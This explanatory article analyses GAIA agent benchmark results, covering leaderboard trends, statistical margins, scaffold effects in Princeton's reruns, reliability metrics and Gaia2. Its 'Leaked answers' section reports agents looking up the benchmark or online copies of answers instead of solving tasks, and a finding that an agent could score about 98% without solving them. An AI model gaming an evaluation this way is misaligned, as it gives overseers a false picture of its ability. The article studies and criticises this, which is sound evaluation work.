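The first rise adds 0.41 to the log-odds of a correct answer, and the second adds 1.21. In a simple model of testing, these log-odds equal the system's ability minus the question's difficulty, so the same gain in ability adds the same amount to them whatever the starting score.

These are the test scores from FRIDAY's entry onwards, using March 2025 for Trase and April 2026 for the first 92.36%:

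| Date | System | Score | Log-odds | Gain per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | FRIDAY | 24.25% | −1.14 | – |
| September 2024 | Trase | 35.55% | −0.60 | 0.07 |
| March 2025 | Trase | 66.78% | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| April 2026 | openJiuwen-deepagent and OPS-Agentic-Search | 92.36% | 2.49 | 0.14 |

Progress was fastest in the middle period in both percentage points and log-odds, but measuring in percentage points exaggerates the later slowdown. The monthly gain fell by more than 60% in percentage points, from 5.2 to 2.0, and by a little over a third in log-odds.

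Which period was faster depends on when Trase's second score appeared. If it appeared after about May 2025, the last period was faster. But h2oGPTe's 65% was probably a test score, and if so, progress was much faster in late 2024 than in any later period. The top score rose from 35.55% to 65% between September and 23 December 2024, a gain of more than 0.3 a month in log-odds, compared with about 0.12 a month from then until April 2026. Part of the late-2024 gain came from h2oGPTe's vote over three samples.

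Using log-odds also assumes that a perfect score is possible. If ten of the 301 questions had unusable answers, the last period's gain would be 0.17 a month instead of 0.14, still below the previous period's 0.22.

### A lead of three questions

CustomGPT.ai's 93.36% beats the earlier 92.36% by three questions. If we treat the 301 questions as a random sample of similar ones, the 95% margin of error for a score of 92.36% is

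1.96 × √(0.9236 × 0.0764 / 301) = 0.030,

or 3 points either way, which is about nine questions. Ten of the entries on Steel.dev's April list fall within 3 points of its top score.

Because the systems answered the same questions, we can also compare them directly. The evidence for CustomGPT.ai's system is strongest if it got everything right that its rival did, plus three more. Even then, if two equally good systems differed on three questions, one of them would get all three right a quarter of the time. If the systems disagreed on more questions, the evidence for a real difference would be even weaker.

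Results also vary between runs of the same system. The agent in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* got 44, 43, 43 and 43 of the 53 Level 1 validation questions right in four complete runs, but even in the two closest runs, five questions were right in one and wrong in the other.

Developers can benefit from this variation by submitting several versions, because the best of several noisy scores is usually a little too high. The April list has four versions of JoinAI and two of Lemon Agent. Lemon Agent also made three attempts at each question, which Jiang and colleagues call pass@3. But the official leaderboard takes one answer per question, so the system presumably had to choose among its attempts without knowing which was right.

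The best agent's 93.36% is good evidence that it scores close to GAIA's annotators on these questions, but for the same reasons it is not good evidence that the agent is better than they are. Alibaba Cloud went too far in describing 92.36% as matching "human experts", because the annotators were not working as experts.

### The forecast of parity in early 2026

Aymeric Roucher, who helped write Hugging Face's agent software, predicted this outcome in a post on Hugging Face. He plotted the test scores and wrote that agents seemed "headed to catch up with the human baseline in early 2026". The post's opening slogan, that 2025 "will be the year of AI agents", suggests he wrote it around the start of that year.

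His forecast was right about the leaderboard. Lemon Agent was two questions short of the human score by 6 February 2026, and two systems had passed it by 16 April. But the forecast concerned only the best entries. Controlled reruns on the validation set gave much lower scores, and the best result in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) was 64.8%.

The prediction also fits a simple trend. A straight line in log-odds through FRIDAY's score and Trase's 66.78% reaches 92% in April 2026, while a straight line in percentage points reaches it in November 2025. Roucher did not explain how he extended his plot, and the fit depends on dating Trase's score to March 2025.

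Roucher also thought that better base models were driving most of the progress, and that agents would improve even faster with models fine-tuned for the work. The first claim is plausible because most of the entries above 90% used GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, though their scaffolds had also changed. NVIDIA trained a model to direct other models and tools, but CustomGPT.ai scored 3 points higher without training a model.

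## What controlled reruns and leaked answers say about the high scores

In April 2026, the best GAIA score was 92.36% on the official leaderboard but 74.5% in Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*. The lower figure is 17.5 points below the human score.

The footnote to Stanford HAI's chart links to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), for which Princeton University researchers run agents themselves under fixed conditions. The chart's source line reads only "GAIA Leaderboard", which could be mistaken for Hugging Face's official leaderboard. HAL uses the validation set, so 74.5% means 123 of 165 questions answered correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, achieved that score in Princeton's own scaffold. Princeton has paused adding new models, according to the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* website.

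The start of the chart is also misleading. Stanford HAI reports a rise from about 20% in January 2025, but that figure reflects which models Princeton happened to test. FRIDAY had answered 34.5% of the same questions a year earlier, and the record before deep research was 63.6%.

Differences between the scaffolds probably explain most of the gap between 74.5% and 92.36%. The two question sets don't explain it, because agents have usually scored higher on the validation set than on the test set.

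### How Princeton reruns GAIA

Developers usually test their own agents with their own methods, so it's hard to tell whether a higher score comes from the model or from everything around it. HAL separates the scaffold from the test. A scaffold only has to accept a question and return an answer, and HAL's software runs it on many machines at once, records every call to the model and adds up the cost. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* paper covers 21,730 task attempts across nine models and nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000 in total. Only two of those benchmarks had previously been used to test four or more of the models in the same scaffold.

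Princeton used two scaffolds on GAIA. One was its HAL Generalist Agent, which it also uses for other benchmarks, and the other was HF Open Deep Research, the open system that Hugging Face first built in 24 hours.

An early version of Princeton University's *GAIA Benchmark* page lists 23 complete runs of the validation set. Claude Opus 4 at its "high" reasoning setting scored highest, answering 107 questions correctly (64.85%) for $666. Claude 3.7 Sonnet at the same setting answered one fewer correctly for $122, but did better at Level 3, where it got 15 of 26 questions right and Opus 4 got 11. Runs cost from under $10 to $1,686, and the most expensive ranked fifth.

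These conditions are modest compared with those behind the top official entries. Princeton's "high" setting limited Claude's reasoning to 4,096 tokens (word fragments), or around 3,000 words. The top entries often combine several companies' models and check their own answers, and some developers worked on them for months.

### The same model in two scaffolds

The table shows models that Princeton ran in both scaffolds. The scores come from the HAL pages above and Princeton University's *HF Open Deep Research* page.

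| Validation score in % | HAL Generalist Agent | HF Open Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.5 | 30.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high | 64.2 | 35.8 |
| o4-mini, low | 58.2 | 47.9 |
| o4-mini, high | 54.5 | 55.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.7 | 50.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30.3 | 57.6 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 106 questions correctly in one scaffold and 59 in the other. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the difference was 72 questions, or almost 44 percentage points. That is more than twice the gap between Stanford HAI's figure and the official leaderboard's.

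Neither scaffold is simply better, since GPT-4.1 did about equally well in both and Claude Opus 4 did much better in Hugging Face's. Some of the low scores probably come from technical faults. It's hard to believe that Claude Sonnet 4.5 is worse at these questions than the older GPT-4.1, or that a larger reasoning budget alone raised Claude Opus 4 from 30.3% to 64.85% in the same scaffold. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* warns that scaffolds can fail silently and make a model look worse than it is.

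Princeton's own scaffold had faults of this kind. The university's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* describes a later audit, which found that the agent failed every task with an Excel file because a software component was missing. The agent also couldn't load parts of many Python packages.

A controlled rerun is good for comparing models under the same conditions, but it doesn't measure the best a model can do. GPT-5 scored 62.8% in HF Open Deep Research, yet most official entries above 90% used GPT-5 as one of their models.

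### How often an agent repeats its success

Princeton's team has since studied whether an agent that answers a question correctly once will do so again. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on the 165 validation questions, giving each model five attempts at each question with the same scaffold. They turned off the models' built-in randomness where they could, though reasoning models don't allow this.

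Their main measure is outcome consistency. If *p* is the share of the five attempts at a question that were correct, the question's consistency is

(2p − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over all questions. A question that the agent gets right every time scores 1, and so does one that it gets wrong every time. Four correct attempts out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04.

The table adds two of the study's other measures. Prompt robustness is the accuracy on reworded questions divided by the accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. Discrimination is the probability that the agent reports more confidence in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The Gemini figures come from Princeton University's *Provider* page on Google, and the GPT-5.5 figures come from Princeton's *Agent* and *Benchmark* pages.

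| Model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Prompt robustness | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7% | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.77 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash's consistency of 0.84 means that between 17% and 25% of the questions had mixed results across its five attempts, since each such question scores either 0.36 or 0.04 rather than 1. Given its 79.2% accuracy, it got between 59% and 74% of the questions right on all five attempts. For GPT-5.5, between 42% and 63% of the questions had mixed results.

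An agent can also score high on consistency by failing reliably. The weakest of the 15 agents answered only 12.9% of questions correctly but had the same consistency score as Gemini 3.5 Flash, 0.84.

Rewording the questions lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash's accuracy from 79% to about 70%. This might mean the model had partly learned the original wording, but GPT-4o wrote the new versions, and some may have been less clear about the answer format that GAIA's strict scoring requires. The most accurate model's discrimination score was 0.57, which means its confidence was almost useless for telling its right answers from its wrong ones. For anyone who wants to use the agent unsupervised, this is more worrying than the drop in accuracy.

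Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability on GAIA barely improved over 24 months of model releases, even though accuracy rose a lot. They used only one scaffold, and a system that checks its work or takes a vote might be more consistent. The official leaderboard shows only one score per entry, so it can't be used to check whether such systems are more consistent.

### Leaked answers

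Repeated attempts show when an agent's answers are unreliable, but not whether it worked them out or looked up leaked ones. OpenAI noted in February 2025 that GAIA's answers were "widely leaked online", so it blocked several websites before testing deep research. Hugging Face has since closed the validation leaderboard because it was "no longer informative". In 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, reported that an agent could score about 98% on GAIA without solving the tasks.

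The Berkeley figure shows what is possible but doesn't measure how many points any real entry gained this way, and there is less evidence on that. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Princeton's team used a language model to review the logs from four benchmarks, which didn't include GAIA, and found agents searching for the benchmark on Hugging Face instead of doing the task. Princeton University reports that when the team audited its GAIA scaffold in 2026, it found "many cases" of agents going straight to online copies of the answers. The team blocked the main sites and fixed two weaknesses in its own setup, one of which had left the answers accessible to the agent.

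Princeton doesn't say how much the lookups raised its scores. On three other benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, Scale Labs found that search agents reached leaked answers for about 3% of the questions. At that rate, an agent would find about five of GAIA's 165 validation answers. The true number could be much higher, because so many GAIA questions require searching the web.

The 74.5% in Stanford HAI's report dates from before the audit, so looked-up answers may have raised it while the Excel fault and the other bugs lowered it. The 79.2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash is more trustworthy because Princeton published it along with the repairs. It is about 5 points higher, so newer models appear to account for only about 5 of the 18 points between the two leaderboards, though the repairs make this a rough estimate.

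### Do private answers protect the test set?

The best defence of the official scores is that Hugging Face has never published the test answers, so copies of the validation answers don't help an agent with the 301 test questions. If leaks were the main reason for high scores, we would expect the highest scores on the validation set, where the answers are public. Princeton's reruns used that set and still produced scores well below those on the official leaderboard.

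Even private answers can spread if developers publish their logs, because a full log of a system that scores 93% contains 93% of the answers. Princeton encrypts its own logs to stop automated programs from collecting them.

Developers can also learn from the leaderboard without seeing any answers. It gives each entry a score for each level, so a developer who submits several versions can keep the changes that raised the score. Some of those changes will improve the agent in general, while others will help only on these 301 questions.

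Then there is luck. Hugging Face says it reports only the best run on the leaderboard, not an average. Princeton's consistency scores let us estimate how much this could matter. Since (2p − 1)² equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), a consistency of 0.84 means that p(1 − p), the variance of a single attempt, averages 0.04. The standard deviation of a score on 301 questions is then

√(0.04 / 301) = 0.0115,

or about 1.2 points. The best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, which comes to 1.3 points, or four questions. That is one more than the top entry's lead, though a more consistent system would gain less from picking its best run. It's nowhere near enough to turn 79% into 92%.

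If defective questions are as common in the test set as anivenu found them to be in the validation set, the test set has about 49. The top system got only 20 questions wrong, so it would have had to give the stored answer to at least 29 questions that were faulty or whose web pages had changed. A good agent could do this legitimately by guessing what a badly worded question means, finding an archived page or remembering the old one. The test set may also have fewer defects than the validation set. But leaked answers and tuning through repeated submissions would have the same effect, and nobody outside the teams can tell which explanation is correct without the logs.

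### Scores on fewer questions or with more attempts

Many published GAIA scores aren't comparable with those on the official leaderboard, even when they are reported honestly. Papers on search agents often use a text-only subset of the validation set, commonly 103 of its 165 questions. This makes sense for a model that can't process images, but it leaves out much of what GAIA tests, such as reading a spreadsheet, listening to a recording or interpreting a picture. An agent that scores 80% on the subset might score much lower on the full set, and the size of the gap depends on how well it handles the missing questions.

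Scores that count several attempts are also too high to compare with the official leaderboard. JoyAgent-JDGenie scored 75.2% on the validation set with a single attempt, and its pass@3 score would be higher if it answered even one of the missed questions correctly on a later try. Comparing that pass@3 score with the leaderboard would give JoyAgent credit for two extra attempts as well as for the easier set.

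Gemini 3.5 Flash's GAIA score depends heavily on the measure used. Its accuracy averaged 79.2% over five attempts. By the same arithmetic as before, it got at least 84% of the questions right on one or more attempts, and at most 74% right on all five. A developer could truthfully publish any of these as the model's GAIA score, but only a single-attempt score is comparable with an entry that submits one answer to each question.

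### Gaia2

Meta released a harder successor, Gaia2, in September 2025. Agents in Gaia2 carry out tasks in a simulated environment with apps such as email and a calendar, rather than finding a fact as in GAIA. The environment can change while the agent is working, so a plan that was right at the start may be wrong a few minutes later.

Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* scores seven abilities separately. The table shows GPT-5's results at its high reasoning setting. Meta submitted them in September 2025, based on three runs.

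| Ability | What the agent has to do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Gather and combine information | 79.6% |
| Execution | Carry out several actions in the right order | 69.2% |
| Ambiguity | Notice that a request is unclear or impossible | 51.9% |
| Adaptability | Change course when something new happens | 40.4% |
| Noise | Cope with failing tools and irrelevant events | 35.4% |
| Agent-to-agent | Work through other agents | 17.9% |
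| Time | Act at the right moment | 0.0% |

The total, 42.1%, is the plain average of the seven. Submitters report their own scores but also publish the logs. Models released since then may do much better.

GPT-5 did best on search, the ability closest to what GAIA measures. It scored zero on timing, but it may have been too slow because at this setting it reasons for a long time before it acts, while the environment's clock keeps running. The zero doesn't necessarily mean that it can't understand a deadline.
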